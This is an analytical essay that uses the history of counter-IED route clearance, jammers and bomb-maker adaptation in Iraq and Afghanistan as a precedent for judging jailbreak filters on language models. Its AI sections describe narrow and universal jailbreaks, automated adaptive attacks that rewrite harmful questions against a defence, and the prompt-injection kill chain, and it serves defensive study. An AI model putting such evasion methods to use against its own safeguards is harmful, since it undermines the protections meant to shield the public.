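# Counter-IED route clearance in Iraq and Afghanistan as a precedent for filter-based jailbreak defence

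## Why compare bomb clearance with jailbreak filters?

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents hid home-made bombs, called improvised explosive devices (IEDs), in and beside the roads that US and allied troops had to use. Route clearance, the work of searching roads for bombs and removing them, became a contest that lasted about a decade. Engineers brought in new detectors, bomb makers changed their bombs, and the Pentagon came to put more of its effort into going after the people and supplies behind the bombs. Companies that run AI models are now in a broadly similar contest. They place automatic filters around their models to block attempts to get harmful output, and some users keep looking for inputs that the filters miss. If the two contests are similar enough, the military record may help in judging how much to expect from a better filter and when the money would do more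 good elsewhere.

### The bombs and the people who looked for them

*Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq* (Wilson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, described the usual IED as a low-technology mine built from the materials at hand. Insurgents hid these bombs behind signs and guardrails, under roadside debris and inside animal carcasses. Some watched the road and triggered the bomb themselves, for instance with a mobile phone or garage door opener, while others left a switch for a passing vehicle to press. Search teams could not rely on any single signature, because two bombs might share neither a trigger type nor an explosive.

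*How the IED Won* (Shell, 2017) attributes 60 per cent of all American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan to IEDs, more than 3,500 in total, and reports that IEDs wounded over 30,000 more Americans. Shell, a US Navy bomb disposal officer who served in both wars, did not include the Iraqi and Afghan dead in these figures. The threat also changed how the army moved. Troops whose job was to protect the population travelled at speed in heavy armoured vehicles, or drove through farmers' fields to avoid the roads. By Shell's figures, a $265 device could disable a $525,000 vehicle.

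Combat engineers and explosive ordnance disposal technicians did most of the bomb clearance. The engineers searched for bombs, and the technicians examined and dismantled what they found, often using a remote-controlled robot to keep their distance. The division was not strict, and foot patrols also swept their own path with metal detectors. A photograph in JIEDDO's *Counter-IED Strategic Plan 2012–2016* (2012) shows a Marine combat engineer looking for a bomb during a census patrol in Helmand province.

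JIEDDO, the Joint IED Defeat Organization, was the Pentagon body in charge of this effort. It grew out of an Army task force of October 2003 and took its permanent form in January 2006, according to DTRA, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Congress made $1.36 billion available to it for that year alone. JIEDDO sorted its work into three "lines of operation", and the names recur throughout the literature:

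- *Defeat the device* covers technology to detect the parts of a bomb, neutralise its trigger and soften its blast. Route clearance belongs here.
- *Attack the network* covers offensive operations against the financiers, bomb makers and trainers, and against the infrastructure that supports them.
- *Train the force* covers the preparation of troops to do both.

In its plan, JIEDDO described defeating the device as "an unceasing effort" but held that a lasting effect would have to come from defeating the adversary's network. The case is attractive as a precedent for AI because of that judgement. However, it was a policy statement about JIEDDO's own programme, and it does not show whether events bore the judgement out.

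### Models, jailbreaks and filters

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or breaking into computers. The training does not remove the model's ability to help with these tasks, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway.

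Jailbreaks differ a lot in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak yields some forbidden information in particular circumstances, while a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions with little change. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, have bypassed the safeguards of every leading model they have examined, although some models took far longer than others.

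A filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks the model's inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* describes it as another AI model placed between the user and the main one. Because it is separate, a filter is like inspecting the traffic on a road, whereas training the model to refuse is more like hardening the vehicle.

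There are two ways to test such a defence. A static test runs it against a fixed list of known attacks and counts how many succeed. An adaptive test uses an attacker who studies the defence first and changes method to defeat it. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) describes the automated form as a search in which a program repeatedly rewrites a harmful question, guided by a score for how likely the target is to comply.

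*SafeInt* (2025) tested its own defence in this way. The defence intervenes in the model's internal representations, so it is not a filter, but a filter could be tested the same way. Two attack programs optimised their prompts directly against the protected model, and their success rate never rose above 8 per cent on two sets of forbidden questions. This is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but the defence's designers chose both programs, which were already known, and a person with a few free weeks and a reason to succeed might try something that neither program does.

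In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a single reported jailbreak. The company could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the cause to be a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the government's report, thought the model had worked as intended, as Willison (2026) records in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. Fortune (2026) reported that access came back about two weeks later, once the government had relaxed the controls. Anthropic and Moussouris both have a point of view (Anthropic had shown her the report, but did not pay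 her), but the dispute is informative because the two sides could not agree on whether what got through was dangerous.

### What the two contests share

Route clearance teams look for rare bombs among mostly harmless debris, and jailbreak filters look for rare dangerous requests among mostly innocent ones. A miss can do great harm, but false positives, which are harmless objects or requests flagged as dangerous, also cause problems. A patrol that stops for every scrap of metal makes slow progress, and Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many users found its safeguards too broad.

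The opponent learns from what gets through. Wilson reported that insurgents in Iraq built more powerful bombs in apparent response to heavier armour. The Pentagon tightly controlled its data on IEDs so that bomb makers would not find out which designs worked, but some companies developing countermeasures complained that they could not get the information they needed. A jailbreaker gets feedback much more easily, by seeing whether the model answers. TDWI (2026), a trade publication, describes the result as an arms race in which filters block known jailbreaks and attackers look for ways around them.

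Brodt and colleagues write that any particular jailbreak loses its effect as vendors update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness persists. A defender who tracks only known attacks may therefore see steady progress.

Individual countermeasures lost value as bomb makers adapted, but by Shell's account the share of IEDs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 per cent early in the wars to 60 per cent by the end of 2011, though Shell does not specify whether that counts bombs seized in stores. It would therefore be a mistake to say that detection failed and that the Pentagon turned to attacking the bomb makers' networks for that reason. This history is not enough to justify giving up on jailbreak filters.

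### An earlier borrowing

People in computer security took an interest in counter-IED work well before anyone was filtering chatbots. In May 2012 Richard Bejtlich, a writer on network defence, published *Comparing IEDs and Digital Threats* on TaoSecurity after watching an interview with Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, then head of JIEDDO. Much of what Barbero described was familiar to Bejtlich. The adversary shared information globally, changed its tools within weeks or months, and imposed huge costs on defenders for very little money. Barbero also said that worrying about the device means "playing defense", which Bejtlich thought was good advice for digital security too.

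Bejtlich also claimed that an influential paper on network defence, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), was inspired by the wish to move "left of boom". The phrase is military slang for the time before an explosion, when it can still be prevented, and refers to a timeline that runs from left to right.

The paper only partly supports this. Hutchins and colleagues, of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, cite a model of the IED "threat chain" among related work, and they suggest in closing that their research may strongly overlap with IED countermeasures. They never use the phrase "left of boom" or credit counter-IED work as their inspiration. They take the term "kill chain" from US targeting doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. Bejtlich may have known more about the paper's origins than they wrote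 down.

That model came from the National Research Council's *Countering the Threat of Improvised Explosive Devices* (2007). A later volume from the National Academies reproduces the chain: raising funds, gathering materials and people, improvising devices, planning and carrying out attacks, observing and evaluating the results, and escaping. The Council's ideal was to put pressure on the adversary at every stage, but it said that limits in understanding and technical capability prevented this.

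Hutchins and colleagues similarly divided a computer intrusion into seven phases. The attacker researches a target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a weakness to run it, installs a hidden way back in, takes remote control, and finally acts on their goal, which is usually to steal data. Two arguments rest on this division. First, the attacker has to complete every phase, so one block anywhere stops the attempt. Second, building everything afresh takes a lot of resources, so attackers reuse tools, and defenders can recognise these even when part of the attack is new.

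Their example comes from Lockheed Martin's own network in March 2009. An email about an aerospace conference arrived with a malicious PDF, and a similar email followed the next day. Nearly three weeks later, a third email carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft and the defenders. A defence that looked only for known flaws would have missed it. But the email had passed through the same internet address as the second one, and its attachment tried to install the same program as the first two, so the defenders could block it.

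The case illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works. The authors chose it from their own company, and three attempts cannot show how often the method succeeds. Yet they conclude from their model that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders", which is a strong claim for so little evidence. The reasoning also depends on attackers reusing their resources. Someone planning a long espionage campaign needs servers, email accounts and working malware, and a bomb maker needs explosives and people to plant the device. Someone typing questions into a chatbot may need only an account and some patience, which would leave defenders fewer steps to disrupt.

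Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. Brodt and colleagues adapt Lockheed Martin's chain and make jailbreaking the second of seven stages, after prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in the material a model reads). A companion article, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), advises defenders to assume that the first stage will succeed and to break the chain later, for instance by restricting what the model is allowed to do. But the article is mainly about malware that hijacks an AI application and then steals data or spreads. When a user only wants a forbidden answer, the harm may follow as soon as the model gives it, leaving no later stage in the software to interrupt.

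Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, liken patching jailbreaks to the cat-and-mouse game of computer security, in which a fix for one attack can leave many similar attacks open. They do not extend the comparison to roadside bombs, and nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of jailbreak filters with counter-IED work. The comparison therefore still needs to be tested, starting with what clearance teams could and could not detect.

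## How did route clearance patrols find bombs, and what limited them?

A route clearance patrol was a slow convoy of armoured vehicles, crewed mostly by engineers. A bomb disposal team travelled with the convoy or came when called. PRI (2016), a US public radio organisation, published a reporter's account of one such patrol near Kandahar, evidently from the summer of 2010. Its seven vehicles drove at five to ten miles an hour and stopped often. The platoon was out for 14 hours and covered 23 miles.

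### From the first signal to an open road

The lead vehicle was usually a Husky, a small vehicle whose driver searched for bombs by driving over them with ground-penetrating radar. Behind it came the Buffalo, a 23-ton vehicle whose operator could dig at a suspicious spot with a long hydraulic arm while staying behind armour. The platoon near Kandahar also carried a robot about the size of a lawnmower. The Husky and the Buffalo both had V-shaped hulls to deflect a blast to the sides, because the crews expected to miss some bombs.

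DVIDS's *Clearing the Way* (2010), a US military news story by a sergeant in the battalion involved, describes a patrol by a platoon of the 1141st Engineer Company, a Missouri National Guard unit. The platoon set out in December 2009 to escort other troops to a base about nine miles away. On a stretch of dirt road, the lead crew reported a "ping", a signal that something might be buried there, and the whole convoy stopped. The Buffalo moved up and its crew dug until they uncovered an anti-tank mine with more explosives beside it. The bomb disposal team took about another hour to remove the explosives, prepare them for demolition and clear the road for traffic. The team blew up the explosives some distance away.

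Soon afterwards a bomb went off under the Husky, but the driver was unhurt. While soldiers loaded the wreck onto a recovery truck, insurgents fired mortars at them from a nearby settlement. Over three days, two platoons encountered a dozen bombs on a short stretch of road. Four of their vehicles were lost or damaged, but they had no casualties.

*Route Clearance Patrols* (Vine, 2011) describes a similar routine in Iraq. Soldiers who spotted a possible bomb first closed off the area and looked for a second one nearby. They then examined the object with a camera on the Buffalo's arm or with a tracked robot, and called the disposal team, who normally blew up the bomb where it lay.

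Engineers sometimes destroyed bombs themselves. A sergeant on the Kandahar patrol had six weeks of extra training and told the PRI reporter that he had destroyed 50 or 60. But he had to hand one over that day because it was inside a building, where only bomb disposal teams were allowed to do the work.

### What the searchers could sense

Metal detectors and radar respond to physical properties that bombs share with many harmless things. Peyton and Daniels explain in *Detecting landmines for a safer world* that a metal detector generates a magnetic field, which causes nearby metal objects to produce a weaker field that the detector picks up. The detector therefore reacts to metal whether or not any explosive is attached, and roads through war zones contain a lot of metal.

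Ground-penetrating radar sends a pulse of radio energy into the soil and measures the reflections. It can detect objects that contain no metal, because it relies on differences in how an object and the surrounding ground reflect the pulse. But the image is much coarser than a photograph, and stones, roots and animal burrows clutter it.

A trained dog smells the explosive, so it is less likely to stop for harmless metal such as a tin can, but the dog and its handler have to get close. Soldiers also searched by eye, and a crew that drove the same road repeatedly could notice when part of it looked different. A Husky driver in Kandahar province told Jackson (2012), in *Route clearance patrols, the men out front*, that he began by checking what had changed since the last visit, and that an unchanged road took some of the pressure off. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Afghanistan, US troops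 thwart IED threat* describes a patrol on which soldiers spent hours calling out dirt piles and old bomb holes to each other over the radio. They found nothing that day but found a bomb the next.

All these methods suffered from false positives. The Kandahar platoon stopped on its way home for what looked like a body under a bloodstained blanket. The Buffalo's operator lifted the blanket with the arm and found nothing underneath. Jackson's platoon leader said that the radar operators got "a lot of hits" and had to tell them apart while driving.

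The best numbers on scrap come from humanitarian demining, which is slower and more thorough than clearing a road for a convoy. Peyton and Daniels report that deminers in Cambodia dug up more than 200 million items between 1992 and 1998, and that fewer than 0.3 per cent of them were mines or other explosive devices. Daniels, in *Ground Penetrating Radar for Buried Landmine and IED Detection*, reports that combining the two sensors reduced false alarms by up to seven to one compared with a standard metal detector, because the combination was better at rejecting small metal fragments.

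Even a good detector raises many false alarms when dangerous objects are rare. In a Cambodian trial of one combined detector between 2006 and 2008, local deminers registered over 1.4 million objects, of which 5,610 were mines. They correctly identified 96.5 per cent of the clutter. The other 3.5 per cent amounted to about 49,000 false alarms, or nearly nine for every mine. The same arithmetic applies to a jailbreak filter if dangerous requests are similarly rare.

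Patrols had little time for false alarms, because searching more thoroughly meant covering less road and somebody was usually waiting to use it. *Route and Area Clearance*, a chapter of a US Army manual, distinguishes a deliberate sweep, in which soldiers on foot check the entire road including its shoulders, ditches and culverts, from a hasty one that relies mainly on eyesight. A deliberate sweep covers 80 to 100 metres an hour and a hasty one 3 to 5 kilometres. At the deliberate pace, the 23 miles the Kandahar platoon covered in a day would have taken more than two weeks of continuous work. DVIDS's *Army, Marines, Afghan National Army team up to clear vital route* reports that crews in Helmand province cleared six to seven kilometres a day in February 2010.

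### About half, and more on foot

Lieutenant General Michael Oates, then the director of JIEDDO, said at a briefing in October 2010 that troops in Iraq had found about 50 per cent of the bombs "used against us" since 2004 (Pellerin, 2010, *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight*). His wording suggests that he left out bombs seized in storage, but he did not define the figure further. Troops on foot with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog did best, sometimes finding as many as 80 per cent, but they also ran the greatest risk because they had to work close to the bombs.

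Benson (2012), in *Detecting Improvised Explosive Devices*, a US Army War College paper, cites declassified data in which troops on foot found 79 per cent of bombs before they exploded and troops in vehicles found 41 per cent. Of the bombs that US forces found, soldiers and Marines found 80 per cent with their own senses and 20 per cent with technology. Benson does not say whether any of these figures include bombs seized from caches. Benson concludes that dogs, people and simple tools were the best detectors, and that the billions spent on technology had not significantly improved the find rate. Dakota Wood, a retired Marine officer quoted in CSBA's *Foot Patrols Boost IED Detection*, likewise thought the key was probably a wary infantryman on foot, perhaps with a dog or a hand-held detector.

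The gap between 79 and 41 per cent is large, and walking probably made some difference, but this was not a controlled comparison. People on foot move much more slowly than vehicles and go to different places, and the figures cover troops in general, not just clearance patrols. Nearly all soldiers could search by eye, while far fewer had radar, so eyes would account for many of the finds even if radar did better wherever crews used it. How much the dogs helped is also unclear. Oates gave his 80 per cent for a patrol with both a dog and a local partner, whereas Benson attributes it to dogs with trained handlers. If foot patrols in general found 79 per cent, then either the dogs added little or many of those patrols already had one.

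It seems clear that the most successful searchers had to stand close to the bombs they were looking for. Benson notes that the US and its allies had no reliable way to detect bombs from a safe distance. Armour let crews survive many of the bombs they missed, but it also kept them in vehicles, from which they found fewer bombs.

### Why a cleared road did not stay clear

The Kandahar platoon found bombs daily, but according to PRI the Taliban often followed behind and planted new ones, so the results of a sweep went out of date. Army doctrine allowed for this. *Route and Area Clearance* tells staff to rate each route red, amber or green based partly on how long ago a team cleared it, and to plan guard posts along the road to make "reseeding" less likely. An article in the army magazine *Engineer* recommends a deliberate sweep when a road first opens and, if possible, every morning after. Troops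 were to secure the road, clear it, run the convoy through and withdraw.

There were far too few troops to guard every road in this way, and too few clearance teams. Benson estimates that Afghanistan needed 75 teams in 2010–11, when the army's 12 specialised companies had three route clearance platoons each, or 36 in all. Benson acknowledges that these numbers are anecdotal. The army filled the gap with other engineers and even artillery units, many of which had no route clearance training before they deployed. According to the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, JIEDDO increased the number of teams from 23 to 56.

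According to the same newspaper, the unit in Khost province before the 1141st Engineer Company had protected its soldiers by using the worst road, Route Alaska, as little as possible. After the 1141st arrived in November 2009, its commander, Captain Brian Sayer, tried to hold the road by sending patrols down it every day. At first his teams hit bombs at two to three times the previous unit's rate, and 25 soldiers, about a quarter of the company, suffered concussions in the first month.

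By the following April his soldiers were finding more bombs than they hit, and some patrols met none. The soldiers thought the insurgents had less time to plant and hide large bombs, and that their own knowledge of the road helped them notice changes. An officer who monitored clearance teams across the country said theirs had the highest find rate most people there had seen. However, the neighbouring district of Terezai had overtaken Sabari, which the road runs through, as a hot zone for bombs. Sayer acknowledged that the bombers might have moved. If so, the company had made one road safer partly by shifting the danger to another, and the find rate on Route Alaska would not have shown it.

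### What the mathematics of clearance adds

*Allocation of clearance assets in IED warfare* (Washburn and Ewing, 2011) models an opponent who keeps mining a network of roads while a defender keeps clearing it, indefinitely. Each encounter between a convoy and a bomb removes the bomb and may damage the convoy. The defender must divide the clearance teams among the roads to minimise the total rate of damage.

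A single road is enough to show how the main quantities interact. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from either war. Suppose that teams sweep the road *s* times a day and have probability *p* of finding any given bomb on each sweep. Convoys pass *v* times a day, and each has probability *h* of setting off a given bomb. A bomb can then leave the road in two ways. Teams find it at an average rate of *sp* a day, and convoys set it off at a rate of *vh* a day. If sweeps and convoys come at random times, the chance that a team gets there first is the first rate divided by the sum of both:

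share of bombs cleared = *sp* / (*sp* + *vh*)

With one sweep and six convoys a day, a find probability of 0.6 and a strike probability of 0.1, both rates equal 0.6 and the share cleared is 50 per cent. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time and keeps the strike probability, *h*, at 0.1.

| Case (illustration) | Sweeps a day | Find probability | Convoys a day | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
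| Starting point | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 50% |
| Bomb makers halve the find probability | 1 | 0.3 | 6 | 33% |
| Teams respond with a second sweep | 2 | 0.3 | 6 | 50% |
| Perfect detector, one sweep | 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 63% |
| Original detector, two sweeps | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 67% |
| Original detector, twice the traffic | 1 | 0.6 | 12 | 33% |

If bomb makers change their devices and halve the chance that a sweep finds them, the defender has to sweep twice as often to find as many as before. Even with a perfect detector, a single daily sweep misses more than a third of the bombs because convoys reach them first. Two daily sweeps with the old detector do slightly better. The value of a better detector therefore depends on how often patrols can sweep.

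The share cleared also falls when traffic increases, even if neither the detectors nor the bombs have changed. The number of bombs planted is not in the formula, so if insurgents plant twice as many, teams still clear half, but twice as many go off. A road could therefore be getting much more dangerous even with a steady find rate like the one Oates reported.

The formula is optimistic because it treats every sweep as a fresh chance to find the bomb. A detector that misses a bomb in the morning may well miss it again in the afternoon for the same reason. Suppose that bomb makers halve the average find probability by making half their bombs undetectable to the current detector and leaving the other half unchanged. One sweep a day then clears 25 per cent of all bombs, two sweeps clear 33 per cent, and no number of sweeps can clear more than 50 per cent. More frequent sweeps help find bombs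 that were missed by chance, but only a different kind of detector would help find the undetectable ones.

The timing of sweeps matters as well as their frequency. If a road has two bombs and insurgents add another every ten hours on average, a team that finds 80 per cent of bombs but sweeps twelve hours before a convoy leaves an average of 0.4. Insurgents then add 1.2, so the convoy faces 1.6. A team that finds only 60 per cent but sweeps one hour before the convoy leaves 0.8, and insurgents add 0.1, so the convoy faces 0.9. If insurgents added a bomb only every hundred hours, the first team would leave the convoy facing fewer bombs, 0.52 against 0.81. Timing therefore matters more when insurgents add bombs quickly. If they plant mainly at certain hours, the best time to sweep is probably after those hours and before the convoy, which may be one reason to sweep in the morning.

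Clearance patrols were difficult to schedule. In an MIT thesis, *Optimization-based routing and scheduling of IED-detection assets in contemporary military operations*, Marks (2009) built a method for scheduling several teams over a road network. Experiments with the method confirmed that planners benefit from knowing when convoys and patrols will travel, but also showed how hard it is to relate the timing of clearance missions to what is known about the risk on each road.

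All these calculations hold the bombers' behaviour fixed while the defender plans. In Washburn's *Ratio Game on a Network*, the bombers also make choices. They decide how to spread their bombs over the network, while the defenders decide which route to take and where to clear. The average number of bombs on a stretch of road is the rate of planting divided by the product of the sweep rate and the find probability, so it depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Washburn assumes that passing traffic removes few bombs, by setting them off, compared with the clearance teams. This is hard to reconcile with Oates's figure, because if troops found only half the bombs, explosions may have removed about as many as the searchers did.

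The more useful result is that secrecy helps the defenders in this game. They do best by choosing among several routes at random and clearing only the one they are about to use. In Washburn's example, a network of five road segments, convoys meet about two-thirds more bombs on average if the bombers know how the defenders have divided their clearance effort. Washburn regards the need for secrecy as the most serious objection to applying the game to a real war, because a clearance patrol is hard to hide for long and the bombers can adjust to what they see. Defenders would then be tempted to clear at the last minute, before the bombers could react, but a platoon that took 14 hours to cover 23 miles could not do that for every convoy.

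## How did bomb makers respond to each countermeasure?

In Washburn's game, the bombers can respond to the defenders only by changing where they place their bombs. Real bomb makers could also change the bombs. Some changes were *evasion*, in which the bomb makers kept their method but made it harder to detect or block, for instance by moving a radio trigger to a signal that the defenders' equipment did not cover. Others were *substitution*, in which they replaced the method with a different one, such as a wire instead of a radio. Bomb makers could also *escalate*, using enough force to do damage even when the defence worked as designed. A single new bomb could combine these changes, but each leaves the defender with a different problem. Updating the existing equipment may deal with evasion, but no update to a jammer will stop a bomb that has no radio.

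Bomb makers can also evade search equipment, since a metal detector may miss a bomb with little metal in it. Radar like the Kandahar patrol's can find many of those bombs. But the best-documented contest was over how bombs were triggered, starting with radio triggers.

### Jammers against radio triggers

A radio trigger lets the bomber choose the target from a safe distance. A jammer drowns out the signal by transmitting on the same frequencies. It protects a convoy but doesn't find the bomb, which remains a threat to the next vehicle without a jammer.

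British forces had already used jammers in Northern Ireland for almost 20 years, and the US Navy had owned a few since the 1990s, according to *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09* (Smith, 2011), an Australian brigadier's study of how the US and Australian armed forces responded to the bombs. Some of the navy's jammers went to Afghanistan in 2002, when radio-controlled bombs first appeared there. The first Warlocks, a new type of American jammer, reached Iraq before the end of 2003.

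Radio-controlled bombs nevertheless became more common over the following year. In September 2003, British defence intelligence estimated that they accounted for about 50 per cent of IED incidents in Iraq, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war. By October 2004, the estimate was around 75 per cent of all IEDs, according to the inquiry's *Military equipment (post-conflict)*.

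Bomb makers most likely had little reason to give up radio because too few vehicles had jammers. In October 2004, British commanders in south-eastern Iraq did not have enough jammers to protect all their troops, and manufacturing delays were holding up the programme to supply more, although its value had risen to over £100 million. Major General Bill Rollo, who had just finished commanding there, reported in December that British soldiers had the best protection in the coalition but were still "well below the scales needed".

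By September 2007, the Americans had spent more than $3 billion on 14 types of jammers, Atkinson (2007) reported in the Washington Post article *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*. Shachtman (2011), in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, put the total at more than 50,000 jammers and more than $17 billion.

These purchases seem to have worked. Smith reports that the proportion of US casualties caused by radio-controlled bombs declined significantly between mid-2006 and late 2007. Shachtman goes further and writes that jammers eventually deprived insurgents in Iraq of their most potent weapon. His account may be too favourable, because he got his access from ITT, the company that made most of the jammers. But the Iraq Inquiry, which had no commercial interest in jammers, also describes bombers in Iraq moving away from radio, which was their most common trigger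 only until mid-2005.

That is about a year before the decline in American casualties began. The Inquiry mainly covered the British sector, so bombers may have switched earlier where more of their targets had jammers. The two sources also measure different things. Smith's figure is a share of casualties, so it would fall if bombs with other triggers became more common or more deadly, even if the number of radio-controlled bombs stayed the same.

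### Keeping the jammers up to date

Bomb makers could respond to a jammer by trying another radio signal. WBEZ's *U.S. Military Searches For A Device To Stop IEDs*, a public radio report, describes a cycle in which American engineers learned to jam one signal, insurgents found a new one, and the engineers had to start again.

The defenders had more to do in each round. They first had to notice that a bomb had gone off despite a working jammer, and then identify the signal from whatever they could recover or intercept. Engineers had to work out how to block it without disrupting anything else. Finally, the new settings had to reach thousands of vehicles across a country at war. Until then, crews relied on jammers programmed for earlier bombs. The bomb maker could start the next round by switching to a different consumer product. JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) said that the enemy could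 draw on $3 trillion of worldwide investment in commercial technology every year.

Troops could not escape this cycle by jamming every frequency all the time, because they needed their own radios, which Atkinson reports the jammers sometimes blocked. A filter that refused every question about chemistry would likewise block legitimate ones.

New settings could not fill every gap in the jammers' protection. The jammers that the Pentagon had sent to Iraq and Afghanistan by 2005 worked only on vehicles. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was aghast to learn that soldiers on foot had none they could carry.

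New hardware took much longer than new settings. Smith counts five years between the first and second generations of American jammers, with the second entering service in Iraq by April 2008. He considers this fast by the army's peacetime standards, and notes that the US also invested heavily in the organisation needed to keep the jammers' programming current. By his dates, casualties from radio-controlled bombs fell before the second generation arrived, so more jammers and better programming may have mattered more than the new model, unless bombers were giving up on radio for other reasons.

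### From radio to infrared and wire

Bombers were already looking for alternatives to radio triggers when radio was most popular. In October 2004, British defence intelligence reported that command-wire bombs, which are set off through a wire, were uncommon but increasing. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the analysts called this a "concerted attempt" to counter jamming and predicted that better jammers would lead to more of it. They also expected bombs with passive infrared triggers, which react to the heat of a passing target, to reach Iraq within a year. Lebanese Hizballah was already using them.

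They were right, and it did not spare the troops. The Iraq Inquiry gives enough dates to follow the British response:

- **May 2005:** The first infrared attacks take place in the British sector.
- **27 July:** Military chiefs hear that the countermeasures under development work only at very short range.
- **26 August:** An official advises the defence secretary, John Reid, to send a device that would set the bombs off early, at an estimated cost of £35 million. Reid agrees four days later.
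- **2 October:** The first two devices arrive in Iraq.
- **11 November:** The Treasury agrees to a request for more money, including £30 million for the initial roll-out.

Two devices reached the country about five months after the first attacks and a year after the forecast. Reid took only four days to decide, so ministers were not the main cause of the delay. The forecast may still have helped, because technical work was at an "advanced stage" by late August and might have started later without it.

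Meanwhile, commanders changed how their troops operated. In Maysan province, where the British had first met the new bombs, patrols used Warriors, which are heavily armoured tracked vehicles, and no longer went automatically to the scene of every explosion, in case there was a second bomb. These changes reduced the risk but also limited what the troops could achieve, even on days when nothing exploded. The military chiefs heard in July that the attacks had tied troops down and that work to build up the Iraqi security forces had stagnated as a result.

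The official who wrote to Reid in August had warned that insurgents had adopted infrared triggers in response to jamming and would probably adapt to the new device too. General Sir Mike Jackson, the head of the British Army, found the device effective as an interim measure when he visited Iraq in October, but he also expected the enemy to adapt. At the end of November, Rollo reported that attacks across the British sector had become fewer but much more effective. The infrared bombs were killing more than one coalition member per attack.

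Jamming drove some bombers in Iraq to use command-wire bombs, which became more common from 2006 because no electronic countermeasure works against them. The Iraq Inquiry calls the wire a "retrograde" technology, as the bomber has to hide it as well as the bomb.

Bomb making developed somewhat differently in Afghanistan. The Iraq Inquiry records that a British review in April 2006 concluded the new bomb technology was highly likely to spread from one war to another. Yet in 2008 JIEDDO described the bombs in Afghanistan as generally less sophisticated than those in Iraq. From March 2007, insurgents in Afghanistan had preferred victim-operated bombs, which the target sets off by driving or stepping on them. Jammers do not stop these bombs, which need no signal, but JIEDDO does not give that as the reason for the preference, and insurgents may have chosen them because they were simple.

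### Armour and bigger bombs

Armour does not prevent an explosion, so a bomber can try to overcome it with more force. American troops first bolted improvised plates, which they called "hillbilly armor", to their vehicles. According to Smith, factory-made kits and armoured versions of the Humvee, the army's standard light vehicle, began arriving in November 2003. By July 2005 US commanders in Iraq had the 9,727 armoured Humvees they had requested.

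From mid-2004, bombers in Iraq commonly used explosively formed projectiles, charges designed to penetrate armour, and the Humvee's armour was no longer enough. One of these weapons killed three British soldiers in a lightly protected Snatch Land Rover in July 2005. The Iraq Inquiry reports that within days, British staff concluded that they could not protect the Snatch or three other vehicle types against them. The Warrior was the only one they could improve, and it received extra armour in September.

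Armoured vehicles were also vulnerable from below. On 3 August 2005, a bomb exploded beneath a 26-ton armoured carrier near Haditha and killed 14 US Marines. Atkinson calls it the deadliest roadside bomb American troops had met in Iraq until then. Over the next year, attacks on the underside of vehicles in the Marines' sector rose from a few a month to an average of four a day. By early summer 2007, bombs that struck vehicles from below were killing more American troops in Iraq than all other kinds of roadside bomb combined.

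The main American response was the MRAP, a family of mine-resistant vehicles with the same V-shaped hull as the Husky and the Buffalo. South Africa had developed the hull to a high standard more than 20 years earlier, so the US did not have to invent it. Even so, according to Smith, troops first requested the vehicles in June 2005 and the programme did not start until November 2006. The Pentagon had delivered 15,000 of them to Iraq and Afghanistan by January 2010.

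Bomb makers probably developed some of their more powerful bombs in response to new armour, but British defence intelligence also attributed their rapid progress to the technical influence of foreign fighters. Its analysts thought that in under three years Iraqi insurgents had far surpassed the expertise the IRA had built up over some 30 years in Northern Ireland. Foreign fighters might have introduced armour-piercing charges to Iraq even if the Humvees had stayed unarmoured.

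Armour remained useful despite the escalation, because most bombs were weaker than the most powerful ones, which could destroy any American vehicle. By Shell's account, armour and jammers together helped to raise the number of attacks per casualty in Iraq from five to 20. In 2005 the number of bombs was growing faster than the number of casualties, and Atkinson quotes Brigadier General Joseph Votel, the head of the Pentagon's IED task force, citing this as evidence that "We are being effective". His claim was reasonable, although bombs had by then killed nearly 500 American troops.

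Large bombs need more explosive and take longer to hide, and the soldiers on Route Alaska thought their daily patrols had denied the insurgents that time. Vehicles that can withstand small bombs and patrols that leave no time to prepare large ones are more useful together than either would be alone.

### What the forced switch was worth

Jammers cut the share of casualties from radio-controlled bombs, the type insurgents favoured, but the total number of bombs in Iraq rose over the same period. Atkinson reports about 50 IED incidents a day in January 2006 and about 100 a day in 2007, counting bombs that troops found as well as those that exploded. The monthly total passed 3,000 for the first time in March 2007.

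The number later fell steeply, and in September 2008 JIEDDO recorded about a third as many incidents against coalition forces as a year earlier. It attributed the decline partly to its own efforts, but also to factors including extra American troops, a ceasefire by a major Shia leader and the decision of many Sunni groups to work with the coalition. Smith also warns that deaths from IEDs rose and fell with the insurgency as a whole. Neither the rise nor the fall in the number of bombs is therefore a good measure of how well the jammers worked.

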